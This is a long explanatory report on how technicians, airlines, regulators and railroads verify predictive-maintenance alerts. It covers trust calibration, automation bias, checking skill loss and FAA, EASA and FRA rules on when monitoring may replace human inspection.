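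Planted test cases can show whether people check. An operator could add an old recording with a known outcome to an analyst's queue, or raise an alert on a machine it knows is sound. Out of ten such false alerts, a technician who inspects every machine would wrongly confirm about one. A technician who inspects half and confirms the rest without looking would wrongly confirm five or six. Planting a real fault is safe only on a test bench or on equipment out of service.

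Planted errors might also encourage people to keep checking, as seeing the aid fail once did in the life-support experiment. But the participants in that experiment had no reason to think the failure was a test. Technicians who know about planted alerts may dismiss a strange but genuine alert as another test. Each planted alert also sends someone to inspect a healthy machine and makes the system appear less precise than it is.

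### Repair steps drafted by a language model

When a language model drafts a whole repair procedure, the technician has to check that each step appears in the approved manual and suits the machine's current condition, and also that the steps are in the right order and none is missing.

The order matters because a troubleshooting guide is often a flowchart, whose arrows show what to do after each test result. *FlowExtract* cites an evaluation of AI models on 13,858 flowcharts. The models recognised the boxes and their text reasonably well, but scored below 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 at identifying which boxes the arrows connected. These models were from the GPT-4V and Claude 3 generation, and current ones may do much better. A model with this weakness could quote every step correctly and still tell the technician to replace a sensor before testing its cable.

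The software presented in *FlowExtract* finds the arrowheads first and traces each line back to its source. On seven test diagrams from a household electronics factory, 86% of the connections it proposed were correct, but it found only 55% of the real ones. Its designers prefer this balance because they expect people to be better at completing a reliable diagram than at spotting an error in a plausible one. They may be wrong, because the research they cite also found that training did little to reduce omission errors. This suggests that people easily overlook what is missing, which in a repair procedure might be the step that cuts off the power.

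Automated instructions can also mislead skilled people. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. A fluent list of repair steps from a language model might be just as persuasive, although the experiment did not test one.

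The software could make the technician's check easier by showing the relevant passage of the manual next to each drafted step. The technician could then compare two short texts instead of searching the whole manual. This proposal is untested, but checking would take much less work than starting from nothing, which is what helped people in the large mazes. The comparison would not show whether a step suits the machine, so the operator could also require a measurement before any step that is dangerous or hard to undo.

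## Does inspection make technicians' trust match the system's reliability?

An inspection helps the technician decide on a repair and gives them evidence about whether the system's alert was right. If technicians learn from these results, their trust should move towards the system's real reliability. How far it moves depends on which cases they see and what happens to the records.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

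Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with questionnaires. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) uses Lee and See's definition, in which people trust something if they expect it to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose.

Reliance is behaviour, such as how often a technician follows the system's advice, and it can differ from trust. A technician who distrusts the alerts may still replace every flagged part to avoid blame. A truck technician who believes an alert may not act on it because the workshop is full.

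An operator can measure calibration by asking technicians what share of alerts they think are correct and comparing their answers with the actual share. In the earlier bearing example, 40% of alerts pointed to a real fault, so a technician who guesses 20% trusts the alerts too little and one who guesses 70% trusts them too much.

Even if every inspection is correct, a technician needs many of them to judge the system's reliability accurately. If technicians each inspect ten of these alerts, about one in six will find two faults or fewer, and about one in six will find six or more. These two groups would form very different opinions of the same system, even though their inspections were all accurate. Sharing results across the workshop would bring their estimates closer together.

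### Wrong alerts and wrong silence

A technician needs to know how far to trust an alert and how far to trust the lack of one. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the system raises an alert, from reliance, which in this narrower sense means carrying on as normal when it does not.

False alarms and missed faults affect these responses differently. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 bearings if the system makes twice as many errors of either kind.

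| | Chance of a fault after an alert | Chance of a fault without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 40% | 1.1% |
| Twice as many false alarms | 25% | 1.2% |
| Twice as many missed faults | 33% | 2.2% |

Extra false alarms give a technician good reason to act on fewer alerts, but almost no reason to worry about unflagged bearings. Extra missed faults double the risk in unflagged bearings, so the technician should inspect more of them.

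*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) reports an experiment in which people did not make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid. The results suggested only a "possible" distinction between compliance and reliance. A technician tired of false alarms may well stop trusting the whole system. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites an extreme case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted, and accidents rose significantly.

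At the truck fleet, reliance was worth more to the company than compliance, because the estimated savings came from making fewer repairs, mostly on trucks without a high-severity alert. Inspecting only flagged trucks does not test that reliance.

### How a good system can look unreliable

Managers use inspection results to judge the system, and developers use them to retrain it. The results can mislead both groups, as a hypothetical example shows.

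A system monitors 1,000 pumps, of which 50 will fail within three months unless someone repairs them. It flags 50 pumps and is right about 40 of them, so its precision and detection rate are both 80%. Technicians inspect the flagged pumps, find faults in 24 and repair them. They clear the other 26, of which 10 are healthy and 16 have faults that are not yet visible. Those 16 pumps fail within the three months, and so do the 10 faulty pumps that the system never flagged.

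The system's apparent precision depends on what the operator counts as a correct alert:

| What counts as a correct alert | Correct alerts out of 50 | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| The pump later failed | 16 | 32% |
| The technician found a fault | 24 | 48% |
| Either of these | 40 | 80% |

Counting only failures penalises the system for the 24 pumps that technicians repaired in time, and counting only inspection results does so for the 16 faults it detected before a technician could.

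The apparent detection rate is even less stable. Just after the inspections, the operator knows of 24 faults, all of them flagged, so the system seems to have missed nothing. Three months later, the operator has had 26 breakdowns. If nobody links the 16 breakdowns in cleared pumps to the earlier alerts, all 26 look like missed faults, and the detection rate appears to be 24 out of 50, or 48%.

The technicians are also likely to trust the alerts too little, because more than half of their inspections found nothing. If a pump that one technician cleared in March fails in May on someone else's shift, the first technician may never hear about it.

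The operator can avoid most of this by following up each cleared pump and checking every breakdown against earlier alerts.

### Letting experts explain what the model got wrong

Nikitin and Kaski (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations*, built a system that lets maintenance experts explain why an alert was wrong, which a record of "right" or "wrong" does not show. The system collects measurements such as processor load, memory use and installed drivers from office computers and servers. A model then predicts which machines will have problems over the next few days, and the experts receive a ranked list every day.

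When experts think a prediction is wrong, they explain in ordinary language how they would have judged the machine. For example, they might say that certain combinations of warnings call for an immediate examination. The developers turn each explanation into a rule and combine the rules with the model:

final score = α × model's score + (1 − α) × score from the experts' rules

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence the model has. Each rule has more influence on machines similar to the one that prompted it.

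Nikitin and Kaski tested this on 21 days of past data from 1,075 computers at one company:

| | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87% | 69% |
| Model with 3 rules | 89% | 67% |
| Model with 20 rules | 84% | 77% |

For every 100 real problems, the 20 rules helped the system find about 8 more but also led to about 4 more false alarms. The F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, rose from 0.77 to 0.81. Three rules did not improve the F1 score.

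In this test, a computer had a "problem" if it had logged an unusually large number of errors and warnings. Nobody had to confirm a failure, so flagged and unflagged computers could be scored in the same way without waiting for an inspection. But a computer can log many warnings and still work well enough for its user.

Nikitin and Kaski also tried the system on live predictions, with experts and customers checking 3 to 26 a day for about nine days. The experts found a problem behind most of them, and a sizeable share matched trouble that users had noticed. The checks took about four hours a week, including the time to contact customers. Because the experts checked only flagged computers, the trial could not measure the detection rate. The researchers projected that the system could halve user complaints, based on the number of problems found per day. They did not measure whether the experts'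 trust became better calibrated.

### Does correcting a system lower trust in it?

People who can correct a system might trust it more because they have some control over it, or less because they spend more time on its mistakes. In a 2020 experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues found that they trusted it less. The researchers showed 153 people 90 photographs in which software had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces and made mistakes on 18. One group corrected the boxes and believed that the software would learn from the corrections. The other only marked each result as right or wrong.

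The group that made corrections gave lower estimates of the software's accuracy and reported less trust in it, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the session. The differences were modest, explaining about 4% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suggest that correcting a mistake takes effort and makes it easier to remember. A technician who must write a report on every false alert, but confirms a correct one with a click, might also remember the false alerts more easily and trust the system less.

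The two groups differed both in what they did and in whether they thought the software was learning. Honeycutt and colleagues separated these two factors in the first of three experiments in their 2026 paper. It involved 107 people, included some data from the earlier experiment, and used software whose accuracy stayed at 80%. This time, neither making corrections nor believing that the software was learning significantly changed trust or estimated accuracy. However, people who made corrections had a more negative view of how the software had changed over the session.

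The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some participants corrected the list of words the software had treated as most important, which had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy either. The researchers conclude that correcting clear-cut errors lowers trust while giving more subjective feedback does not. But the significant drop in trust comes from the 2020 experiment, and none of the experiments varied subjectivity while keeping the task the same.

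Participants also misjudged the trend in accuracy, even though they reviewed every output. On average, they thought that the face detector became less accurate over time and that the text classifier improved, but both stayed at 80% throughout. The researchers had excluded anyone who was poor at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Checking each output was therefore not enough for people to judge the system's overall performance accurately. Operators could show technicians a running count of correct and false alerts so that they do not have to judge from memory, although these experiments did not test that.

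All the groups judged the software's outputs, so the experiments cannot show whether people who check outputs trust a system more or less than people who do not. The sessions also lasted less than half an hour on average, and mistakes had no consequences, so a technician who climbs a ladder because of a false alert may react more strongly than the participants did.

### Routines that turn results into improvements

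Inspection results can improve a system only if somebody collects them and has the authority to change the system. At the German chassis plant described earlier, staff discussed warnings, breakdowns and false alarms at team meetings. The most experienced operators could propose and test a change, such as a new threshold, then submit it to someone higher up for approval. This gave the people who inspected the machines a say in the system.

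The plant can adjust a warning threshold after a few bad warnings, but retraining the model requires developers and a larger set of documented errors. The plant also has to decide when not to retrain, because technicians can hardly learn how reliable a system is if it changes every week, and the plant may later need to work out which version was running when a defective part left the line.

The most direct way to learn whether a repair was necessary is to leave it undone and watch the machine, since a repair removes the evidence. But in a car plant a wrong guess can stop production. Management therefore has to agree in advance which alerts staff may test this way and accept the consequences when a test goes wrong, because nobody will volunteer if the operator on duty takes the blame for a breakdown.

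A second German car plant, with about 15,000 employees, introduced predictive maintenance from the top down. Its decision to control all the robots from headquarters led to numerous technical problems, some expensive. Researchers studied both plants mainly through interviews and did not measure whether any routine made the alerts more accurate or the staff's trust better matched to the system's reliability.

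### Losing the skill to check

An inspection is only as reliable as the technician's ability to recognise a fault. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models what happens to this ability when an automated checker takes over much of the work. In the model, people and the checker examine the same work until the checker stops working and people have to check alone. In a workshop, the checker might stop working because the sensor network fails or a new type of machine differs too much from those in the training data.

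They measure skill with the sensitivity index d′, a standard measure in psychology that rewards correct detections and penalises false alarms:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. The Boeing inspectors who found 70% of the cracked tie-clips and wrongly marked 4% of the sound ones as cracked would score about 2.3.

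Skill changes from one period to the next according to a simple rule:

skill next period = what survives of today's skill + what practice and training add

Practice costs money because working by hand is slower. The organisation in the model chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs, including the harm from undetected errors. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice and training. This result assumes that the checker replaces some human skill, and it may not hold if a tool makes expert judgement more valuable.

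The table gives the share of errors detected in Gan and Gan's simulation, with a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Checker working | Checker has just failed | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checker | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium checker | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong checker | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, the organisation stops routine practice altogether. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff detect about one error in five, and after ten periods of rebuilding they are still slightly behind the staff who had the weak checker. The model does not fix the length of a period, so a workshop cannot use these figures to judge whether recovery would take weeks or years.

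Letting skills decline can still be sensible. Over a long run that includes checker failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. The decline matters most if the organisation relies on its staff as a backup. It then needs a reserve of skill, because training that begins after the checker fails may come too late. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above the required level until then, they must start about 37% above it (1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37).

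All these figures come from assumptions, but researchers have measured weaker unaided performance in other professions. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study could not rule out other causes, such as a change in patients or in effort. In a test of 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was.

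None of this evidence establishes how fast automation weakens checking skill or how long the skill takes to rebuild. Gan and Gan propose to find out by introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and regularly testing them without it. Nobody has yet reported such a trial with maintenance technicians.

Some regulators already require practice. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. In aviation, the FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, but government auditors reported in 2016 that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so.

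Requiring technicians to inspect every alert would preserve some of their skill, since they would keep handling and measuring real parts. But they would mostly judge parts the system had already picked out, and would get little practice in searching for faults, the task in which the Boeing inspectors missed so many cracked rivets. Regularly inspecting unflagged equipment without the system's help would give them that practice.

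## How do airlines and aviation authorities treat predictive alerts?

Airlines already receive many predictive alerts. Boeing alone manages a catalogue of thousands of alerts, covering many components on different types of aircraft. An airline can often decide for itself how to act on these alerts, but it needs its aviation authority's approval before it can rely on monitoring in place of a required inspection.

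### An alert's life at Boeing

Sindewald and colleagues divide an alert's life cycle into development, service and retirement. Before analyzing any data, Boeing's engineers describe how the part normally behaves and how it fails, and they work out from the costs how well the alert must perform. They then test it on live data, because an alert that worked well on past records may only reflect what its developers hoped to find, and its recipients may not find it usable.

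Once airlines receive the alert, Boeing can track two rates. The alert rate is the number of alerts per flight, and the utilisation rate is the number of alerts per flight that airlines act on. If a fleet makes 10,000 flights and receives 20 alerts, and the airlines act on 12 of them, the alert rate is 2 per 1,000 flights and the utilisation rate is 1.2 per 1,000. A fall in the utilisation rate may mean that airlines have lost confidence in the alert or that the fault has become rarer, so Boeing needs both rates to interpret the change.

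A new alert begins with a "burn-in" period. Boeing checks whether the alert appears more or less often than expected, but waits to judge its performance formally because airlines need time to work out what to do with it. As they start to use it, their feedback helps engineers improve it. The alert reaches its "steady state" once its use has levelled off and the aircraft collects the necessary data. Sindewald and colleagues consider this the best time to measure how well the alert prevents failures.

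For a rare fault, that measurement could take years. If a fault occurs once in 20,000 flights and the fleet makes 500 flights a day, the fleet would take 1,000 days to accumulate 25 faults.

Boeing reviews an alert for retirement if its alert rate or utilisation drops sharply, if it never reaches the required performance, or if a new design removes the fault. Sindewald and colleagues warn that keeping outdated alerts leads to fatigue and distrust among the people who receive them.

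The alert for the 737 MAX's fan air modulating valve, described earlier, has been through most of this cycle. Boeing developed it because maintenance warnings from the valve had become a leading cause of schedule disruption across the worldwide fleet. The first version could process recordings only after they reached the ground, but the second processes the data on the aircraft and can raise the alert in real time.

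The supplier then modified the valve so that its seal is less likely to tear. Boeing is now switching off the alerts for airlines that have reported making the change, which has already taken many years because so many valves need it. Airlines have also asked for an alert for the modified valve, but it has no single obvious fault like the torn seal. Boeing expects this alert to need a new measurement, the electric current in the valve's motor.

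### Acceptance is not accuracy

Sindewald and colleagues propose screening alerts by how often airlines accept them. They recognise that this can undervalue accurate alerts, which airlines may reject or let expire because data are missing or spare parts are unavailable. An alert may also be useful to an engineer planning future maintenance but not to a controller handling today's flights.

The valve alerts could run into similar problems. An airline that receives both versions of an alert might act on the faster one and let the other expire. An airline that has modified its valves without telling Boeing would be right to reject alerts that are still accurate for older valves.

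The opposite mistake, trusting an unreliable alert, is harder to discover because a high acceptance rate can hide it. Suppose a pump alert appears 100 times and only 30 of the pumps are faulty, but technicians trust it and replace 90. A valve alert also appears 100 times and is right 80 times, but a parts shortage limits the airline to acting on 50. The pump alert has a 90% acceptance rate and the valve alert has 50%, even though the valve alert is more accurate.

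Boeing examines the lowest-scoring alerts more closely, so it would find that the valve alert has a precision of 80% and would probably correct its mistake. Nobody would examine the pump alert, even though at least 60 of the 90 replacements were needless. Because of automation bias, an inaccurate alert therefore escapes review. The remedy is to check the workshop findings on parts removed after a random sample of accepted alerts, although some early faults will not show up there.

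### What the industry says about false alerts

In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* reported that maintenance companies were adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. Air International had already quoted an industry interviewee, Miret Mora, in 2023 warning that predictive maintenance could create unnecessary work on the aircraft and, when airlines remove parts early, more "no fault found" results.

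Aviation Maintenance Magazine's *Human Factors for Maintainers in a Digital World*, a sponsored feature from 2025, reports the views of industry figures on how technicians respond to AI recommendations. Michael Parrish, president of the maintenance company Elliott Aviation, warned that technicians may assume the system is always correct or dismiss useful information that conflicts with their experience. Phillip Jasper, a human factors specialist at the consultancy J.S. Held, recommended a set procedure for resolving such conflicts, so that technicians can disagree with the system without fear of repercussions. These opinions fit the experiments on automation bias, but neither gave figures for how often technicians make either mistake.

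Vendors publish figures that are nearly always favourable. Lufthansa Technik, a maintenance company, sells software that monitors the Airbus A320's bleed air system, which supplies hot compressed air from the engines. In Aviation Week's *Predictive Maintenance's Promise, Part 1*, the company's head of digital solutions said the software had significantly reduced no-fault-found results by identifying the root cause of a problem. The article also credits the software with 50% fewer grounded aircraft and 30% fewer engine removals among the company's A320 customers.

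This does not necessarily contradict Miret Mora's warning. Better diagnosis keeps technicians from removing the wrong part, but earlier detection means the right part shows less damage in the workshop. Both affect an airline's no-fault-found rate, so the rate could rise or fall as prediction improves.

Boeing advertises customer results including savings of $1.2 million a month, a 64% reduction in average delay time and an 80% decrease in recurring delays linked to aircraft systems. It does not name the airlines or give the baseline for these results. Vendors tend to advertise their best results, and an airline is likely to start by monitoring whichever system caused the most trouble the year before. Delays from that system would probably fall somewhat even without the software. These figures are less informative than the truck fleet study, which tried to separate the tool's effect from other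 changes.

### Who releases the aircraft

After maintenance, someone must certify that the aircraft can fly again. At an American airline, an authorised mechanic or repairman with an FAA certificate signs an airworthiness release or a log entry. The signer certifies that the work followed the airline's manual and that they know of no condition that would make the aircraft unairworthy. For airliners in the EU, under Regulation 1321/2014, certifying staff authorised by an approved maintenance organisation issue a certificate of release to service after verifying that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered.

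An alert cannot replace this signature, because it estimates the condition of a part and does not certify the work or the aircraft. It may be the reason for ordering the work, and the signer may consider it as part of the evidence.

A mechanic's signature releasing an aircraft after maintenance does not show that the alert was correct. If a mechanic replaces a healthy valve because of a false alert and fits the new one properly, the mechanic can legitimately release the aircraft. The signature makes someone accountable for the work, but an airline that counts signed-off jobs as confirmed alerts will overestimate its system's precision.

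An unresolved alert does not always mean that the aircraft has a defect. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (Advisory Circular 43-218, 2022) gives the example of brake wear. The approved limit might require action when 2% of the wear material remains, but an airline may choose to remove the brake at 5% to avoid a more expensive overhaul. If a brake has worn past only the airline's stricter limit, the FAA does not necessarily regard it as faulty until the airline starts the work.

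### What the FAA asks before monitoring replaces an inspection

The FAA has stricter conditions for "maintenance credit", which an airline needs before it can use monitoring alone to decide that a system is safe or to change its inspection programme. With this credit, an airline could check tyre pressure from sensor data instead of sending someone out with a gauge. The circular is guidance, so an airline may propose another way to comply with the regulations.

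In the first of two parts of approval, the FAA approves the monitoring system as part of the aircraft's design. The company that holds the design approval, often the manufacturer, analyses how serious a failure of the monitored system would be. It then sets minimum standards for how often sensors take readings, how the aircraft transmits them, how software analyses them and how much data may be missing. The standards also cover computers on the ground, many of which are ordinary commercial equipment. If the monitoring fulfils a legal requirement, such as an inspection ordered by an FAA airworthiness directive, the monitored system counts as critical by default.

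SAE's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025), a standard from an engineering association, applies the same principle by requiring more dependable monitoring where a failure would have more serious consequences for the aircraft. It includes a checklist for demonstrating that the monitoring is dependable enough.

Second, the airline needs its own authorisation, Operations Specification D302. It must notify its FAA office at least 90 days before it intends to use the monitoring for credit. It has to identify the fleet, specify how it will use the data and name the responsible part of its organisation. It also has to train everyone involved, from data analysts to mechanics. An airline may hire another company to run the programme but remains responsible for it.

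When monitoring replaces a physical test, the FAA still requires whoever decides from the data that a system is safe to hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. That person could, for example, use the data to verify that a system works without opening the aircraft. An airline may also use monitoring for the tests before a return to service, but only if the design holder's maintenance instructions include this.

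The FAA does not allow monitoring to replace a required inspection item, which is work that a second, independent inspector has to check because a mistake could endanger the aircraft. If data are missing, the airline may have to return to the ordinary manual task. Otherwise, it could mistake a broken data link for a healthy aircraft, since neither produces an alert.

Under the circular, airlines should also learn from the system's errors. Larger operators feed the results into the programmes they already use to monitor their maintenance. Operators without such a programme should report to the FAA and the design holder when the system misses a fault it was certified to detect, or detects a fault that a workshop test does not confirm. Reports of both kinds of error make it possible to estimate the detection rate as well as precision.

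### Is Boeing's system "regulator-approved"?

Boeing says its Airplane Health Management service is the only predictive maintenance product approved for performing scheduled maintenance based on an aircraft's actual condition, and that this applies to "select" Boeing fleets.

The FAA's process allows the kind of approval Boeing claims. But Boeing does not say on its product page which regulator gave the approval, which fleets it covers or which inspections the monitoring replaces. The claim could be true even if the approval covers only a few tasks on one type of aircraft and most of Boeing's thousands of alerts are still only advice.

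Under the FAA's process, a customer would need its own authorisation in addition to the approval of Boeing's design. An airline considering the service should therefore ask for the document recording the design approval and a list of the inspections it covers. The FAA says this document may be a service bulletin, a service letter, an entry in the aircraft's type certificate data sheet or, for equipment added later, a supplemental type certificate.

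Boeing's claim to be the only approved supplier is harder to check. The circular does not reserve such approvals for aircraft manufacturers, and it allows airlines and other companies to analyse the data.

### Europe's levels of AI

The FAA's circular covers health monitoring whether or not it uses machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing rules specifically for AI. EASA (2026) summarised its approach in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and listed predictive maintenance among the uses the industry is exploring. The agency distinguishes four levels of AI by the role left to people. The maintenance examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from EASA.

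| Level | What the AI does | Possible maintenance example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts flight recordings for storage |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Flags a valve for a technician to consider |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight | Books a valve replacement that a supervisor can cancel |
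| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Reschedules maintenance by itself |

Most of the alerts discussed so far would belong to Level 1, but the difference between Levels 1 and 2 can be small in practice. If a technician approves every valve replacement without looking, the system is nominally Level 1, but the software is in effect making the decisions.

EASA's paper states that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that people may trust a system too much or too little. EASA calls for a clear and workable human role, which includes training, responsibility and the ability to override the system. It also suggests that authorities ask whether that role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For a maintenance department, this would include asking whether technicians have the time, access and tools to inspect what the system flags.

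According to the paper, a tool may also not need "qualification", a formal demonstration that it is reliable enough for its use, if people fully and independently verify its output. Without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk if an organisation relies on its output in safety-related work. A company could therefore avoid the cost of qualifying its software by paying technicians to check the output.

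How much safety this provides depends on what counts as full and independent verification. A desk review of the chart the software used is less independent than a physical inspection. If technicians check only flagged parts, neither method covers the parts the software classified as healthy.

### The status of EASA's proposal

EASA published its proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU AI Act, which leaves their application in aviation to the sector's own rules. The proposal would first support the use of AI in the aviation domains that the Act identifies, and could later extend to others. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as technology-neutral and says they cover subjects including human oversight, transparency and safety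 throughout a system's life.

The proposal is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the consultation had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, is due to follow. Airlines cannot yet assume that the final rules will treat a technician's check as sufficient oversight for a maintenance system.

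EASA is also still developing its guidance. It extended the guidance to Level 2 systems (EASA, 2024), and in June 2026 it released a draft that adds Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It invited comments on the draft until 12 August.

### Adding a check or removing one

An alert that leads to an extra check needs much less proof than one that replaces an inspection. The FAA requires authorisation if an airline wants to use monitoring to adjust its approved programme, but not for extra tasks that the airline sets itself and that do not affect airworthiness.

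In a hypothetical example, an airline has 1,000 parts, 10 of them faulty. Its scheduled inspection finds 80% of the faults, and a new monitoring system flags 60% of them.

| What the airline does | Faults found out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Scheduled inspection only | 8 |
| Scheduled inspection, and replaces every flagged part | about 9 |
| No scheduled inspection, but replaces every flagged part | 6 |
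| No scheduled inspection, but inspects flagged parts and replaces those with a confirmed fault | about 5 |

The second row assumes that the system's misses are unrelated to the inspectors' misses. If the system finds only faults that the inspectors would have found, the airline still finds 8 faults, and its main loss is the money it spends on false alerts. Without the scheduled inspection, the same system leaves more faults in service. Having a technician confirm the alerts does not fix this and, in the last row, leaves even more faults in service.

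To justify dropping the inspection, the airline needs good evidence of the system's detection rate. To be 95% confident that the system detects at least 95% of faults, the airline would need to see it detect 59 in a row, because a system with a detection rate of only 95% would have less than a 5% chance of doing so (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If one part in 100 is faulty, the airline would need about 5,900 inspections alongside the monitoring to encounter 59 faults. Since its inspectors recognise only 80% of faults, it would need about 7,400. The result could still overstate the detection rate if the faults that inspectors recognise are also the easiest for sensors to detect. Tests with deliberately damaged parts could provide evidence sooner, as long as the damage resembles damage that occurs in service.

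The table does not account for how often each method checks a part. Monitoring can check it on every flight, while a scheduled inspection may happen only once in hundreds of flights. A system that detects fewer faults overall could still prevent more failures if it detects the fast-growing ones between inspections. The airline therefore has to compare how many failures each method prevents over the whole interval, as well as how many faults each finds on the day of the inspection.

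## What has happened on railways where machines and people inspect the same equipment?

American freight railroads have argued for years over whether machine measurements of track allow them to schedule fewer independent inspections by people. The airline in the last example faced a similar choice. Whether a person must confirm each machine finding is a separate question that has caused much less argument.

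### What the machine measures and what a person sees

Federal rules require inspectors to look over most main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow-moving vehicle. Some lightly used freight lines need only one inspection a week.

Automated systems use lasers and other sensors on a rail vehicle to measure the track's geometry, including the gauge (the distance between the rails), how far each rail strays sideways or up and down, and how much higher one rail is than the other. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates track safety, sorts track into classes, each with its own speed limit and tolerances. A geometry defect is a measurement outside the tolerances for the track's class, and trains must slow down until a crew repairs it. If the defect lowers the speed limit by two or more classes, the FRA calls it a "multiclass drop" defect.

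Many of these systems ride on ordinary trains. The FreightWaves opinion article *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* points out that they measure the track under the weight of a loaded train. A walking inspector sees the track unloaded, when rails that spread under a train may look normal.

But geometry is only part of the track's condition. In a 2023 letter quoted by Judge Smith in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024), the FRA listed problems that automated inspection cannot detect directly: poor drainage, vegetation, the condition of the wooden or concrete ties under the rails, defects in the bars that join rails, and problems with switches and crossings. Some of these eventually distort the geometry, but an inspector may notice a blocked drain long before the track sinks. Railway Age's *FRA to Congress* quotes the agency's conclusion that no combination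 of available technologies could detect every defect covered by the track rules.

The two sides give very different accounts of how much automated inspection can find. James Graves, a judge who partly dissented from Smith's ruling, wrote that the FRA and the railroad BNSF agreed that automated inspection was significantly better at finding most defects. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, claims that it can detect only 26% of track defects and that only a person can find the other 74%, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Both could be right if they count different things, since a machine could find most of the defects on a line but be unable to detect most of the types in the rulebook. Neither count shows which defects are most likely to derail a train.

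### From test programmes to a court order

In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began approving programmes in which the largest freight railroads tested more frequent automated measurement with fewer visual inspections. BNSF's programme covered 1,348 miles of rural track in Nebraska and Wyoming. The D.C. Circuit (2019) rejected a petition from opponents challenging the approval. By January 2023, six large railroads had run such tests (FRA, 2023).

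BNSF asked in 2020 to extend the arrangement to its whole network. In January 2021 the FRA granted a waiver, a temporary exemption from the rules, for only 4,635 miles between Chicago and Los Angeles. BNSF soon asked to add another 4,717 miles, including its route from Chicago to Seattle. The FRA refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee was still trying to agree on national rules. It also turned down a similar request from Norfolk Southern that year and then ended the remaining test programmes. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* describes the agency's position as "belt and suspenders", meaning that BNSF could measure as often as it liked but had to keep the full schedule of visual inspections.

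BNSF took the refusal to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In the first ruling, *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) set the refusal aside as arbitrary and sent the matter back to the FRA. The FRA refused again in June 2023, with a longer explanation. By the time the court ruled again in June 2024, the advisory committee had given up without reaching agreement, which removed the agency's main reason for waiting.

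The court also found that the FRA had applied the wrong test by demanding proof that the expanded waiver would improve safety. The law requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". Smith also held that the FRA had failed to explain why it now gave weight to concerns about undetectable defects that it had rejected in 2021. The court ordered the agency to expand the waiver. Graves agreed that the refusal was unlawful but would not have told the agency responsible for safety what to decide.

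The judges were reviewing the FRA's reasoning and its earlier commitments to BNSF, and did not measure what happens to hidden defects when inspectors visit less often. Their ruling is often relevant to claims that automated inspection has proved itself, because they had called BNSF's use of the first waiver "an unqualified success". In a proposed rule that October, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) praised automated measurement for detecting small changes in geometry quickly and accurately, but maintained that it was no substitute for visual inspection.

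### What the railroads asked for and what they got

On 24 April 2025 the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, asked for a waiver for all its members. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December, issuing a five-year waiver open to all railroads, including commuter lines.

| | Ordinary rule for most main lines | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
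|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry measurement | Not a condition | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to deal with a multiclass drop defect found by machine | – | 48 hours | At once |
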